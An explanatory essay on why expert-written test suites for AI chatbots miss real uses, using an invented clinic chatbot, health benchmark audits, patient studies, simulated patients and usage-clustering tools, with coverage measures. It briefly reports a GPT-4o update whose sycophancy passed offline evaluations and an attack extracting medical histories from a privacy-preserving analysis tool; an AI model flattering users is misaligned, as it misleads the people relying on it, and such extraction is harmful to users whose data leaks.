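Suppose that everyone who uses the clinic's chatbot could instead have taken the same question to a physician. Let a(u) be the chance that someone with a question of kind u would do so. The share of that kind among the questions physicians hear is then:

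Share heard by physicians = p(u) a(u) / Σ p(v) a(v)

The sum in the denominator covers all kinds of use, v. With the clinic's real shares and invented values for a(u), the result is:

| Kind of use | Real share of chatbot traffic | Chance of raising it with a physician | Share of what physicians hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom questions | 40% | 50% | 66.7% |
| Medication questions | 20% | 40% | 26.7% |
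| Reading lab results | 30% | 5% | 5.0% |
| Personal crises | 10% | 5% | 1.7% |

Lab results and crises make up 40% of the chatbot's traffic but less than 7% of what the physicians hear. Even physicians with perfect memories would expect a mix close to the one in their test suite, which was 70% symptoms and 30% medication. More years of practice would not correct their expectations, because the additional patients would come to them in the same way.

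Slovic and colleagues attribute some errors about risk to accurate perception of misleading samples. Their best evidence comes from comparing people's estimates with newspaper coverage. Students and members of a civic organisation estimated how many Americans die from various causes. They judged accidents to be about as deadly as diseases, although diseases killed about 15 times as many people. Two newspapers on opposite coasts had published more than three times as many articles about deaths from accidents as about deaths from disease.

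Across 41 causes of death, people's estimates correlated at about 0.70 with the number of deaths the newspapers reported. After the researchers controlled for the real number of deaths, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.85 for the two papers. The newspapers may not have caused the errors, since editors may cover what people already worry about. A physician's appointments are also quite different from a newspaper. The study makes the explanation credible, but the values of a(u) at a real clinic could be much less extreme than in the table.

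Seeing only some cases can also make experts better at remembering dangerous uses. People with serious symptoms are more likely to see a doctor, so severe cases may be more common in a physician's memory than in a chatbot's traffic. This would support the view that experts remember dangerous uses even when they forget common ones, though they may still miss dangers that people reveal to a chatbot but hide from professionals.

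People may also ask a chatbot for things they would never ask the professional it resembles. *The Study of the Application of a Keywords-based Chatbot System* examined the logs of an early chatbot for teaching foreign languages and found that only about 11% of its users talked about English. Many treated it as a friend rather than a teacher and told it about private emotional problems. An experienced language teacher would have had little reason to expect this from lessons with students.

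### Comparing experts' predictions with logs

No published study appears to have directly tested the central claim that experts' assumptions about use lead them to omit important uses. The simplest way to settle the dispute would be to have domain experts predict what people will ask a model, then compare their predictions with usage logs.

The closest evidence comes from astronomy. Hyk, McCormick and colleagues (2025), in *From Queries to Criteria*, gave astronomers at the Space Telescope Science Institute a chatbot that answered questions using research papers. Over four weeks, 35 people sent it 368 queries. The researchers sorted the queries by type and interviewed 11 users about why they had asked their questions.

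Nine of the 11 had asked about things they already knew, mainly in their own speciality. One asked a question that their own recent paper could answer. Only three described queries inspired by real needs, such as looking up an unfamiliar concept from a discussion group. Others tried to trick the chatbot, and one of them checked whether it would cite an April Fools' paper about a star.

It makes sense for experts to test a chatbot on topics they know, because they can tell whether its answers are right. But people often use chatbots to ask about things they don't know, and most of these experts' tests won't cover that use. The expertise that helps them score answers may therefore also narrow the questions they ask.

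About 16% of the queries in the logs asked the chatbot to find papers on a topic, or a specific paper or author. The developers had not designed it for this because astronomers already had good search tools. Some astronomers kept making these queries even after getting poor answers. Users rated about half of the replies to these queries negatively, and fewer than one in ten positively.

This exclusion was deliberate, but it shows that "they have a better tool for that" can be a poor prediction of what users will do. The study can't show how well experts predict use, because nobody asked the astronomers or the developers to predict it. The users were also experts, and many were testing the chatbot rather than relying on it.

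A direct test would also need a comparison group of receptionists, engineers and patients who write their own lists for the same chatbot. Without one, if the clinic's physicians omitted uses that make up 40% of real traffic, we couldn't tell whether being physicians was the reason. On current evidence, expertise seems to help people notice gaps in a familiar subject and find what matters in a complicated specification, but it seems to hurt when they have to imagine someone who knows much less. Nobody has measured which effect is larger when experts write tests for an AI model.

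### Debugging the clinic's chatbot

Whatever the reason for an omission, debugging can make its effects worse. Suppose the clinic's team works through its 13 failing tests until the chatbot fails only 1% of symptom questions and 1% of medication questions. The improvement also appears in the team's conversations with patients, but the fixes don't affect how the chatbot handles lab results or personal crises.

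Suite's failure rate = 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 1% = 1.0%

True failure rate = 0.4 × 1% + 0.2 × 1% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.1 × 20% = 7.1%

Debugging has cut the suite's failure rate by more than 60%, from 2.6% to 1.0%, but the true rate by only about 12%, from 8.1% to 7.1%. The true rate was about three times the suite's rate before debugging and is now about seven times that rate. Patients are better off, with ten fewer failures in every 1,000 conversations, but the suite has become a worse guide to how often the chatbot fails.

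More debugging of the same kind can achieve little. Even if the chatbot never failed at another symptom or medication question, the true failure rate would still be 6.5%, because the omitted uses alone produce 65 failures in every 1,000 conversations. Their share of all failures rose from 80% before debugging to 92% after it.

The omitted uses might not stay the same, however. A change to a model or its instructions often affects more than the cases it was meant to fix. If the team told the chatbot to admit when it was unsure, this might also improve its answers about lab results. If the team told it to stick to symptoms and medication, it might start to brush off people in crisis. The suite would give the same result in every case:

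| Effect of the fixes on omitted uses | Suite's failure rate | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before debugging | 2.6% | 8.1% |
| Failures at both omitted uses fall by half | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| No effect | 1.0% | 7.1% |
| Failures in crisis conversations double | 1.0% | 9.1% |

In the last row, debugging has made the chatbot worse overall, even though the suite shows a large improvement. Similarly, the GPT-4o update did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations despite its sycophancy.

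The team is also likely to add tests for the wrong uses. Yang and colleagues observed that testers who find a failure tend to search for similar ones. After fixing an error about painkiller doses, the physicians might add 20 more dose questions, giving more weight to a use that already has too much. Each round of debugging would add tests, but not for the uses that cause most of the failures.

Beliefs about why a system failed can also narrow the search for the cause. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review of earlier research, reports that confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs, increases defects in released software and sometimes leads programmers to misidentify why a program failed. These findings concern ordinary software, but a physician who believes that patients ask about medication could make a similar mistake. Seeing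 a poor answer about a blood-thinning drug, the physician might correct the chatbot's drug information without noticing that the patient had pasted in a lab result.

Finally, a low failure rate gives the team a reason to stop. If the clinic had decided to launch once failures fell below 2%, the chatbot would now qualify. Halving its errors on lab results would have prevented about 22 failures in every 1,000 conversations, more than twice as many as all the work on symptoms and medication prevented. But the team saw no failing tests that would have led them to try it.

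## How far health tests differ from real use

The clinic example is invented, so it shows only how an omission could distort an evaluation. Health is a good field to look for real gaps in, because researchers have published large sets of test questions and studies of what people ask chatbots about their health. They have also run experiments in which ordinary people used models to work through cases written by doctors.

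### An audit of six benchmarks

Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, examined the contents of six public health benchmarks. The team, all employees of Apple, started with 20,034 queries and removed 1,327 that seemed to come from health professionals. The other 18,707 came from these sources:

| Source | Benchmarks | Queries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
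| Short questions typical of web searches | HealthSearchQA, MashQA | 6,663 | 36% |
| Posts to a forum where physicians reply | MedRedQA | 5,081 | 27% |
| Simulated conversations with a chatbot | HealthBench | 3,692 | 20% |
| Synthetic prompts built around sleep and fitness data | Two Google Fitbit sets | 3,271 | 17% |

The researchers described each query using 16 fields. Some fields cover context, such as the patient's age group and whether the query includes lab values. Others cover the medical topic or what the person wants to do, such as check symptoms or manage a condition. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to fill in the fields for most queries and fixed rules for the Fitbit prompts.

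To check GPT-5.2's labels, the team had a second model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, classify 4,967 HealthBench queries. The two models agreed 90% of the time on average, and 84% on what the person mainly wanted. Two physicians then reviewed 80 HealthBench queries and found about 97% of GPT-5.2's labels reasonable. They checked only three fields and judged labels they were shown instead of choosing their own, which makes agreement more likely. Neither check covered the search questions or forum posts.

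Managing a chronic disease was the aim of 5.5% of the queries, whereas chronic conditions are the main reason for 39% of visits to doctors' offices in the United States. Preventive care was the aim of 2.7% of queries and is the main reason for 23% of visits. Lab results appeared in 5.2% of queries, and text copied from a medical record in 0.6%. Suicidal thoughts and self-harm together appeared in less than 0.7%. Only 4.6% of queries mentioned a patient over 65, and 6.4% concerned children. Rajkomar and colleagues conclude that good scores on these benchmarks may not carry over to the ways people use health chatbots.

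### Chatbot traffic instead of clinic visits

The 39% comes from a national survey, the National Center for Health Statistics' *Characteristics of Office-based Physician Visits, 2018*. But people don't take the same questions to a chatbot as to a doctor. Someone may need an appointment to renew a blood pressure prescription but is unlikely to book one to ask how a vaccine works. A test suite that matched clinic visits would have the same bias as a physician who knows only the patients who come in.

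Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues (2026), in *How people use Copilot for Health*, offer a closer comparison. They used a language model to classify more than 500,000 health conversations that people around the world had with Microsoft's Copilot in January 2026, leaving out business and educational accounts. The table sets their results beside the audit's, with some of the audit's categories combined to match Copilot's as closely as possible:

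| Kind of question | All six benchmarks | HealthBench alone | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| General health information | 29.3% | 7.7% | 40.7% |
| Symptoms and test results | 29.0% | 40.6% | 10.9% |
| Conditions and medication | 14.5% | 27.8% | 8.0% |
| Fitness and lifestyle | 20.8% | 7.3% | 9.0% |
| Medical research and study | 1.1% | 4.6% | 11.6% |
| Letters, forms and other documents | 0.4% | 1.5% | 9.8% |

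By this measure, the benchmarks contain too many questions about conditions and medication, not too few. The categories match only roughly. For example, Copilot's "general information" includes many questions about specific treatments, some probably from people taking them. But even if the true share in Copilot were twice as large, the sevenfold gap that the audit found for chronic disease would not reappear.

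The apparent shortage of lab results also shrinks. Requests to explain lab or imaging results made up 12.8% of Copilot's symptom category, or about 1.4% of all its health conversations. By comparison, 3.5% of the benchmark queries, and 1.4% of those in HealthBench, aimed to interpret a test result. However, 593 of the 657 benchmark queries with this aim were forum posts, in which people had usually described the results as part of their own story. Interpreting a whole report that a patient has pasted in is a different task. *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026) lists lab results and clinical documents among the recurring themes in health questions to Google's Gemini app, but HealthBench contains only 17 consumer queries with text copied from a medical record.

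The age figures are weaker evidence than they look because the audit's "standard adult" category, which covers 89% of the queries, includes people who gave no clue to their age. A typical HealthSearchQA question is seven words long, which leaves little room to mention age. Real users may leave out their age just as often.

The largest gap in the table, which the audit does not discuss, is in paperwork. Almost a tenth of Copilot's health conversations were about it, but the benchmarks hardly test it. Some of these conversations may have come from professionals, whose queries the audit removed. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that paperwork was much more common on desktop computers than on phones and peaked during working hours. But patients also need help with insurance forms and letters to specialists, which a physician who thinks of a health chatbot as a source of medical advice could easily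 forget.

Copilot is only one product, and the usage a health test should match depends on what the model is for. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) classified 1,192 messages that patients sent to another chatbot, and 66.7% were about symptoms, six times Copilot's share. HealthBench's emphasis on symptoms would suit that chatbot quite well.

The audit gives no figure for suicidal thoughts and self-harm in real traffic, so it can't show that a 0.7% share is too low. The number of queries is a bigger concern than their share, because only nine of the HealthBench queries mention suicidal thoughts. A model that mishandled one such message in ten would have a 39% chance of getting all nine right.

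### What physicians contributed to HealthBench

The audit provides less evidence about experts than its conclusions might suggest. Almost two thirds of the queries were search questions or forum posts, so physicians' ideas about what patients ask can't explain the gaps in those queries. Of the benchmarks, HealthBench involved physicians the most.

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that the company built it with 262 physicians practising in 60 countries. It has 5,000 conversations, each with a *rubric*, a list of criteria for judging the model's reply. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each criterion is worth a positive or negative number of points. A rubric could award points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance and deduct points for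 recommending a drug without asking about allergies.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese medical benchmark, compares the two in detail. Physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation. GPT-4.1 grades each reply against the criteria, and OpenAI checked its grading against physicians'. A reply can make up for failing one criterion by doing well on others.

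A language model generated most of the conversations in OpenAI's HealthBench. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* calls them real-world conversations, but *ClinConsensus* describes them as mostly model-generated, with some prompts from people trying to make models fail and some based on searches. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* also calls them simulated. OpenAI had criticised earlier evaluations for not reflecting realistic scenarios.

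HealthBench therefore uses physicians mainly to judge answers, which is what they do best. Its mix of questions resembles the one the clinic's physicians chose, since 57% of its consumer queries are about medication or checking symptoms. But this may reflect the choices of OpenAI's staff or the tendencies of the model that generated the conversations. For example, 194 of the queries mention the period after childbirth and only 45 mention high blood pressure. Few physicians would expect that ratio from the public, but it could easily arise if a model generated many variations on a few starting ideas.

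### Whether models do worse on neglected uses

Rajkomar and colleagues did not test any models, so they could not measure how much these gaps distort a score. The distortion depends on the model's failure rates. They argue that developers should first establish where evidence is missing, much as researchers report who took part in a clinical trial even if nobody knows whether the treatment works differently for other people. This is a good argument for publishing what a benchmark contains.

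Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, provide some of the missing evidence. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which contained 15,555 conversations about health. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the safety of ChatGPT's replies from 1 to 7. The researchers called a conversation high-risk if its worst reply scored 3 or less. The share of high-risk conversations depended strongly on the kind of question:

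| Kind of question | High-risk conversations (range across the four countries) |
|---|---|
| General health information | 7.9–11.9% |
| Emotional wellbeing | 22.7–34.3% |
| Symptoms and health concerns | 33.4–40.3% |
| Conditions and ongoing care | 39.8–47.7% |

These ratings come from a model and don't record actual harm. One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in each, such as unsafe advice about doses or a failure to refer the person to a doctor. However, the researcher was looking for the reasons behind the ratings and was not acting as an independent clinical judge. The ratings also depend partly on how much harm a bad reply could do, so general questions would look safer even if ChatGPT made just as many mistakes on them.

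Symptom questions are among the most heavily tested, yet they were almost as risky as questions about ongoing care. The results therefore don't suggest that models do badly at a use because benchmarks neglect it. A more likely explanation is that both kinds of question call for advice that someone may act on.

But the differences are large enough for the mix of questions to matter. Suppose there were only three kinds of question, with high-risk rates of 10% for general information, 37% for symptoms and 44% for conditions. The overall rate would be about 37% with HealthBench's proportions and about 20% with Copilot's, so using HealthBench's proportions would overstate the high-risk rate in Copilot's traffic by 17 percentage points. This is only an illustration, because it combines different products and users, and it is not a criticism of HealthBench as a tool for finding faults.

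Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also found that a conversation's risk can depend on what the person has said in earlier conversations, which a list of topics would not reveal. For 5,657 of the conversations, they gave the judge a profile of what the same person had previously told ChatGPT, such as that they had an ulcer or an eating disorder. The share of high-risk conversations rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe no longer did. The share rose most for fitness advice, from 28–38% without the profile to 55–68% with it.

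Some of this increase may come from the method. A judge that has just read a list of someone's illnesses may become more cautious about any advice, and ChatGPT may not have had access to the earlier conversations when it replied. But the right answer to "How do I start fasting?" still depends on whether the person asking has a history of an eating disorder, and a test suite that contains only the question can't distinguish the two cases.

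### The same case with a person in between

Patients may also describe a problem differently from the doctors who write the tests. In a randomised study, Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much this matters (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026).

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then gave 1,298 people in the UK up to two scenarios each and asked what they would do and which conditions they had considered. Participants used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), except for a control group, who used whatever they would normally use at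 home.

When the models received the full scenario and the questions directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the right action, and worse at naming relevant conditions.

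Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. The models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations with participants, compared with 95% when the models were given the full scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important details, and the person supplied more later in only seven of those. Participants then failed to pass on many of the models' correct suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at choosing among them.

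Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The doctors had chosen every topic that participants brought up, so the shares of the topics were the same with and without a person. Only f(u), the failure rate for each kind of use, changed. Adding more topics to a suite would not correct this. Testing on recorded conversations would catch part of the problem, because real messages leave out details too. But someone who scores only the model's replies would still give full credit for a correct suggestion that the patient then ignored.

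Ordinary benchmarks did little to predict how poorly participants would do when using the models. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions on the same conditions as their scenarios from MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of the participants using it got that scenario right.

The participants were paid £2.25 to play patients whose symptoms were described in a paragraph. Someone with a real headache would know more about it than the paragraph contains and would have a stronger reason to get the answer right, though fear or pain might make it harder to explain. Knowing when to call an ambulance is also more important than naming the condition, and the gap between models and participants was much smaller on knowing when to call.

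The study is also a poor guide to how often people go wrong with today's models, because its data date from August to October 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether this will help users. A model that asks better questions might help them, since *SymptomAI* (2026) found that diagnoses were more accurate when a chatbot interviewed people about their symptoms than when it let them guide the conversation.

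Newer models don't necessarily give safer advice in real conversations, though. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the share of high-risk health conversations rose with each main version of ChatGPT from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. The rise may have happened because people began to trust newer models with harder questions, not because the models got worse. The trend still gives developers a reason to repeat Bean's experiment with current models instead of assuming that higher benchmark scores have solved the problem.

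### Simulated patients

Repeating such an experiment for every release would be slow and expensive. Developers can instead have a language model play the patient, as the university team did when it built a simulated instructor. When Bean and colleagues tried this with their own scenarios, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations, far more often than the real participants did.

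The simulation also failed to show which scenarios people would find hard. The simulated patients' results were unrelated to the participants' results for naming conditions, and only weakly related for choosing an action. Simulated patients also behaved too consistently. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did.

*The Average Patient* (2026) examines this lack of variety. Its researchers asked 17 models to fill in psychiatric questionnaires as patients with a stated condition and severity, and compared their answers with those of real people. One of the questionnaires, the PHQ-9, asks about nine symptoms of depression and scores each from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). People with the same total can have very different symptoms, so the researchers measured how far apart two respondents with the same total t typically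 are:

D(t) = average of Σ |X_k − X′_k|

X_k and X′_k are the two people's scores for symptom k, and the sum runs over all the symptoms. Suppose one person scores 2 on all nine symptoms, while another scores 3 on six and 0 on the other three. Both have a total of 18, but the distance between them is 12. The distance between two simulated patients who both answer 2 to everything is zero.

Across the questionnaires, simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real respondents with the same total. They tended to have nearly every symptom at a middling level. At PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24, real people answered "not at all" to 10–15% of the questions, while the models gave that answer to at most 4.5%. Larger models and more elaborate patient descriptions reduced these differences but did not remove them.

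In a separate comparison, students who pretended to have been injured answered "not at all" 0.9 times as often as students who really had been injured. Models playing an injured student gave that answer at most 0.37 times as often as the injured students, so the difficulty of acting does not fully explain the difference between the models and real students.

A clinic that tested its chatbot on 1,000 simulated patients with depression would have few or no patients who feel worthless yet sleep well, so it could not find out whether the chatbot recognises that a symptom is absent. The number of patients would make its coverage of depression seem thorough, but if the clinic divided its uses more finely, it would find that many of them had no tests.

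Simulated patients can also make a good system look bad. When the researchers told a model playing a patient only how severe its depression was, it often reported more symptoms than that severity implies. An AI interviewer placed only a quarter of these patients in the intended severity range, but about half when the patients were given real people's symptom profiles. These profiles also restored half to two thirds of the variation missing from the interviews.

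Simulated patients also differ from real ones in how they change during a conversation. *PSI-Bench* (2026) found that simulated patients with depression typically moved from dwelling on their problems to talking about change by about the third turn, while more than 40% of the real patients kept describing their problems throughout the first 16 turns. Testing a chatbot on these simulated patients would show little about how it responds to someone who does not quickly feel better.

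Real conversations can help researchers build better simulators. Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026), in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, analysed 2,053 conversations between patients and a chatbot and found that people varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. The researchers then built a simulator with separate settings for the medical facts and for the patient's emotional state, conversational strategy and writing style. Fifteen people tried to tell its conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

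This result is impressive, but it concerns how realistic each conversation looks. Realistic conversations can still be too much alike, a fault that *The Average Patient* found by comparing whole groups. Matos and colleagues did include some variety by using five types of patient to test how well four models judged the urgency of a case. Clinicians graded 1,164 of these cases, and the patient's communication style could significantly change a model's urgency rating.

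The clinic's physicians could use a simulator like this to check whether the chatbot gives an anxious patient who writes in fragments the same advice as a calm one who lists every symptom. But they would still have to decide what each simulated patient wants to know. If they included only questions about symptoms and medication, the test would not show how the chatbot responds to a patient who pastes in a lab result.

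## Measuring a test suite against observed usage

Once its chatbot has been running for a few months, the clinic can compare its 500 tests with what patients asked. Some evaluators would treat the resulting coverage as a number to compute and then raise. Others object that the number depends on how someone sorted the conversations, and that many teams know too little about their real traffic to make the comparison. Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues (2026) take a version of the second position in *Coverage, Not Averages*, which examines tests of document search. They argue that evaluators should report results for each kind of query instead of relying on one overall average, because the true mix of queries is often unknown.

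### From logs to a list of gaps

The comparison takes six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recorded conversations from a period long enough to include both busy and quiet weeks.
2. Sort the conversations into kinds of use by what each person wanted. The categories should come from the conversations, because a list that the physicians drew up beforehand would have no place for a use they had not thought of.
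3. Sort the tests into the same categories, following the same instructions.
4. Calculate each category's share of the conversations and its share of the tests, and compare the two.
5. Read examples from every category that has conversations but no tests, and decide which of them need tests.
6. Estimate how much traffic belongs to kinds of use that did not appear in the sample.

The *reference distribution* is the distribution a test suite is compared against. For the clinic, it is the mix of uses in its own logs. Choosing a different reference can change the result. The audit of health benchmarks found far too few questions about chronic disease relative to visits to doctors' offices, but no such gap relative to Copilot's traffic.

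A modest sample is enough to estimate the share of common uses. Lab results make up 30% of the clinic's traffic, and in most random samples of 1,000 conversations their share would be between 27% and 33%. Sorting the conversations by use is harder, because they are private and a large product may receive millions of messages a day.

### Sorting conversations without reading them

Anthropic built a tool for this called Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). It uses language models to summarise conversations, so analysts see only descriptions of large groups. A model first answers a question about each conversation, such as what task the person wanted done. Clio then converts each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and groups answers with similar embeddings into clusters. Another model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and a short summary.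 Finally, Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with "writing assistance" and work down to help with a dark comedy.

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. The model that describes each conversation has instructions to leave out private information, and so does the model that summarises each cluster. Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations. Another model then reads the summaries and removes any that still contain private details. When Tamkin and colleagues checked a run on 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final summaries.

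In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are probably messier, and a 6% error rate matters more for rare uses than for common ones. If only 1% of conversations belong to a category, a few others wrongly sorted into it could double its apparent size.

The method is cheap, at about $49 for 100,000 conversations, and it can find uses that few test writers would list. In Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app, Clio found clusters of people who wanted dream interpretation or a game master for a role-playing adventure.

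Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (October 2026) reported on 250,000 conversations from one week. About 0.51% of US conversations were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for. At that rate, 250,000 conversations would include about 25 such requests.

Outside researchers have also begun to use such data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups designed their own studies and Anthropic collected the data. Groups at Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations, and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, received results from about 250,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic reviewed every cluster by hand before sharing it. The pilot excluded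 business customers, so it provides little evidence about how a hospital or law firm uses Claude under a company contract.

Clio's privacy protections can fail. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) report in *CLIOPATRA* that an attacker could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial medical chats they tested on a local copy of Clio.

Privacy protections also limit coverage. If a tool discards clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, a sample of 1,000 can't reveal any use that makes up less than 5% of traffic. Larger samples reduce the problem, but 25 requests for voting advice would still fall below the minimum. Anthropic counted those requests by looking for political ones, but a team can't search that way for uses it hasn't thought of.

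### Three measures of the clinic's gap

Suppose the clinic has sorted its conversations and tests into the four kinds of use from the earlier example. As before, p(u) is a use's share of real traffic and q(u) is its share of the tests. The simplest measure is the omitted share, the fraction of traffic that belongs to uses with no tests. Here it is 0.4, because lab results make up 30% of traffic and personal crises 10%, and neither is tested.

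The *total variation distance* also counts uses that have tests, but too many or too few:

Total variation distance = ½ Σ |p(u) − q(u)|

For the clinic, the four differences are 0.3, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, and half their sum is 0.4. The clinic would therefore have to replace 40% of its tests to match its traffic. It could replace 150 symptom tests and 50 medication tests with 150 tests about lab results and 50 about crises.

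The total variation distance can't be smaller than the omitted share. The two are equal here because symptoms and medication each make up a larger share of the tests than of observed usage. If either were underrepresented in the tests, the distance would be larger.

Researchers also use the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. If h(u) is the average of p(u) and q(u), then:

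Jensen-Shannon divergence = ½ Σ p(u) log₂[p(u)/h(u)] + ½ Σ q(u) log₂[q(u)/h(u)]

Terms with a share of zero count as zero. Suppose someone flips a coin to pick either a random conversation or a random test, and reveals only what kind of use it is. The divergence is the average information, in bits, that the kind of use gives about whether the item was a conversation or a test. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no uses in common. For the clinic, the two sums are about 0.15 and 0.32, so the divergence is about 0.24 bits. Many papers report its square root, the *Jensen-Shannon distance*, which is about 0.49 here.

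Here are the same measures after two changes, one to the tests and one to the categories:

| | Omitted share | Total variation distance | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original suite, four kinds of use | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Five tests added for lab results and five for crises | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Original suite, lab results filed under symptoms | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

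In the earlier example, adding ten tests eliminated the omitted share but barely changed the total variation distance, because most of the omission error became weighting error.

Five tests also provide little evidence about a use. The chatbot misreads 15% of lab results, but it would have a 44% chance of passing all five tests. Klearman and colleagues grouped the medical documents in NFCorpus into clusters by topic. The standard test queries touched 51% of the clusters, but on the researchers' stricter measure, only 11% of the documents were in clusters with at least five queries. When they generated new queries to fill the gaps, these figures rose to 90% and 53%.

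None of these measures includes severity, so the clinic has to consider separately how dangerous each omitted use is.

### How finely to divide the uses

The last row of the table comes from relabelling alone. Someone at the clinic might reasonably classify a patient's pasted lab result as a symptom question. Symptom questions then make up 70% of the traffic and 70% of the tests, which looks like a perfect match. The omitted share falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

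The chatbot still fails in 8.1% of real conversations. In real use, it fails 7.6% of the time in the merged category, which includes lab results. But the tests for that category contain only ordinary symptom questions, on which the chatbot fails 2% of the time. The error is now in the failure rate within the category instead of in the category shares, and none of the measures can detect it there.

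Merging categories can only lower all of these measures or leave them unchanged, and splitting categories does the opposite. The clinic's coverage would be 100% if it put everything into a single category called "health questions", and close to zero if it treated every differently worded message as a separate use. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the team also publishes its categories.

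That is a serious objection to comparing coverage figures from different teams, but some ways of dividing up uses are still better than others. The clinic should separate two uses if the chatbot is likely to fail at them at different rates or in different ways. Reading a table of lab values requires different skills from discussing a headache, so combining them could hide poor performance on one. Dividing headache questions by day of the week wouldn't help, because the day has no bearing on how the chatbot performs.

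Klearman and colleagues used NFCorpus to test the effect of cluster size, scoring search results on a scale where 1 is perfect. With 155 clusters, the average score ranged from 0.44 in the worst cluster to 0.63 in the best. With 669 clusters, it ranged from 0.40 to 0.86. Statistical modelling was a single cluster at the coarsest level, while finer levels separated survival analysis from meta-analysis. Broad categories can therefore hide large differences, although some of the wider range is probably chance because smaller clusters contain fewer queries.

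The way queries are divided into clusters can determine which product a team buys. Klearman and colleagues compared two embedding models for document search on 1,000 resampled sets of queries. OpenAI's model won 32% of the comparisons when every query counted equally and 63% when every cluster counted equally. Under the second method, splitting one topic into three clusters would triple its weight, even though the method sounds fairer to neglected topics.

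If a team chooses its categories before it sorts the tests, it is less likely to pick ones that make coverage look high. It can also report coverage at several levels of detail, which is easy with a hierarchy like Clio's. If coverage is 90% with ten categories and 45% with 200, the clinic has tested most broad topics but missed many specific uses within them.

### Estimating what the sample missed

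The logs can also contain too few conversations to reveal every kind of use. Suppose the clinic sorts its 1,000 conversations more finely and finds that 40 kinds of use appear exactly once. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, uses this count to estimate how much traffic belongs to kinds that did not appear at all:

Share of unseen kinds ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ conversations in the sample = 40 ÷ 1,000 = 4%

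Setting aside one of the clinic's 1,000 conversations at random shows why this works. Its kind is absent from the other 999 only if that kind appeared exactly once, and the chance of this is 40 in 1,000. The next new conversation should have about the same chance of being a kind the clinic has not seen.

The algebra gives the same answer. In a random sample of N conversations, a use with real share p appears exactly once with probability Np(1 − p)^(N−1). Adding this up over all uses and dividing by N gives the expected value of the estimate, while the second line gives the expected share of traffic that the sample misses:

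Expected Good-Turing estimate = Σ p(1 − p)^(N−1)

Expected share of unseen kinds = Σ p(1 − p)^N

The two differ only by a factor of 1 − p in each term, which is very close to 1 for rare uses.

If 40% of the sampled conversations have no matching test, 40% is a fair estimate for all traffic, including kinds of use too rare to appear in the sample, so the 4% does not need to be added. The Good-Turing estimate becomes important when the clinic starts filling the gaps. If the clinic wrote tests for every kind of use in the sample, the tests would cover the whole sample, but about 4% of traffic would still be of kinds the clinic had not seen. Some of the physicians' own tests might cover these, which is a good reason to keep tests for dangerous uses that do not appear in the logs.

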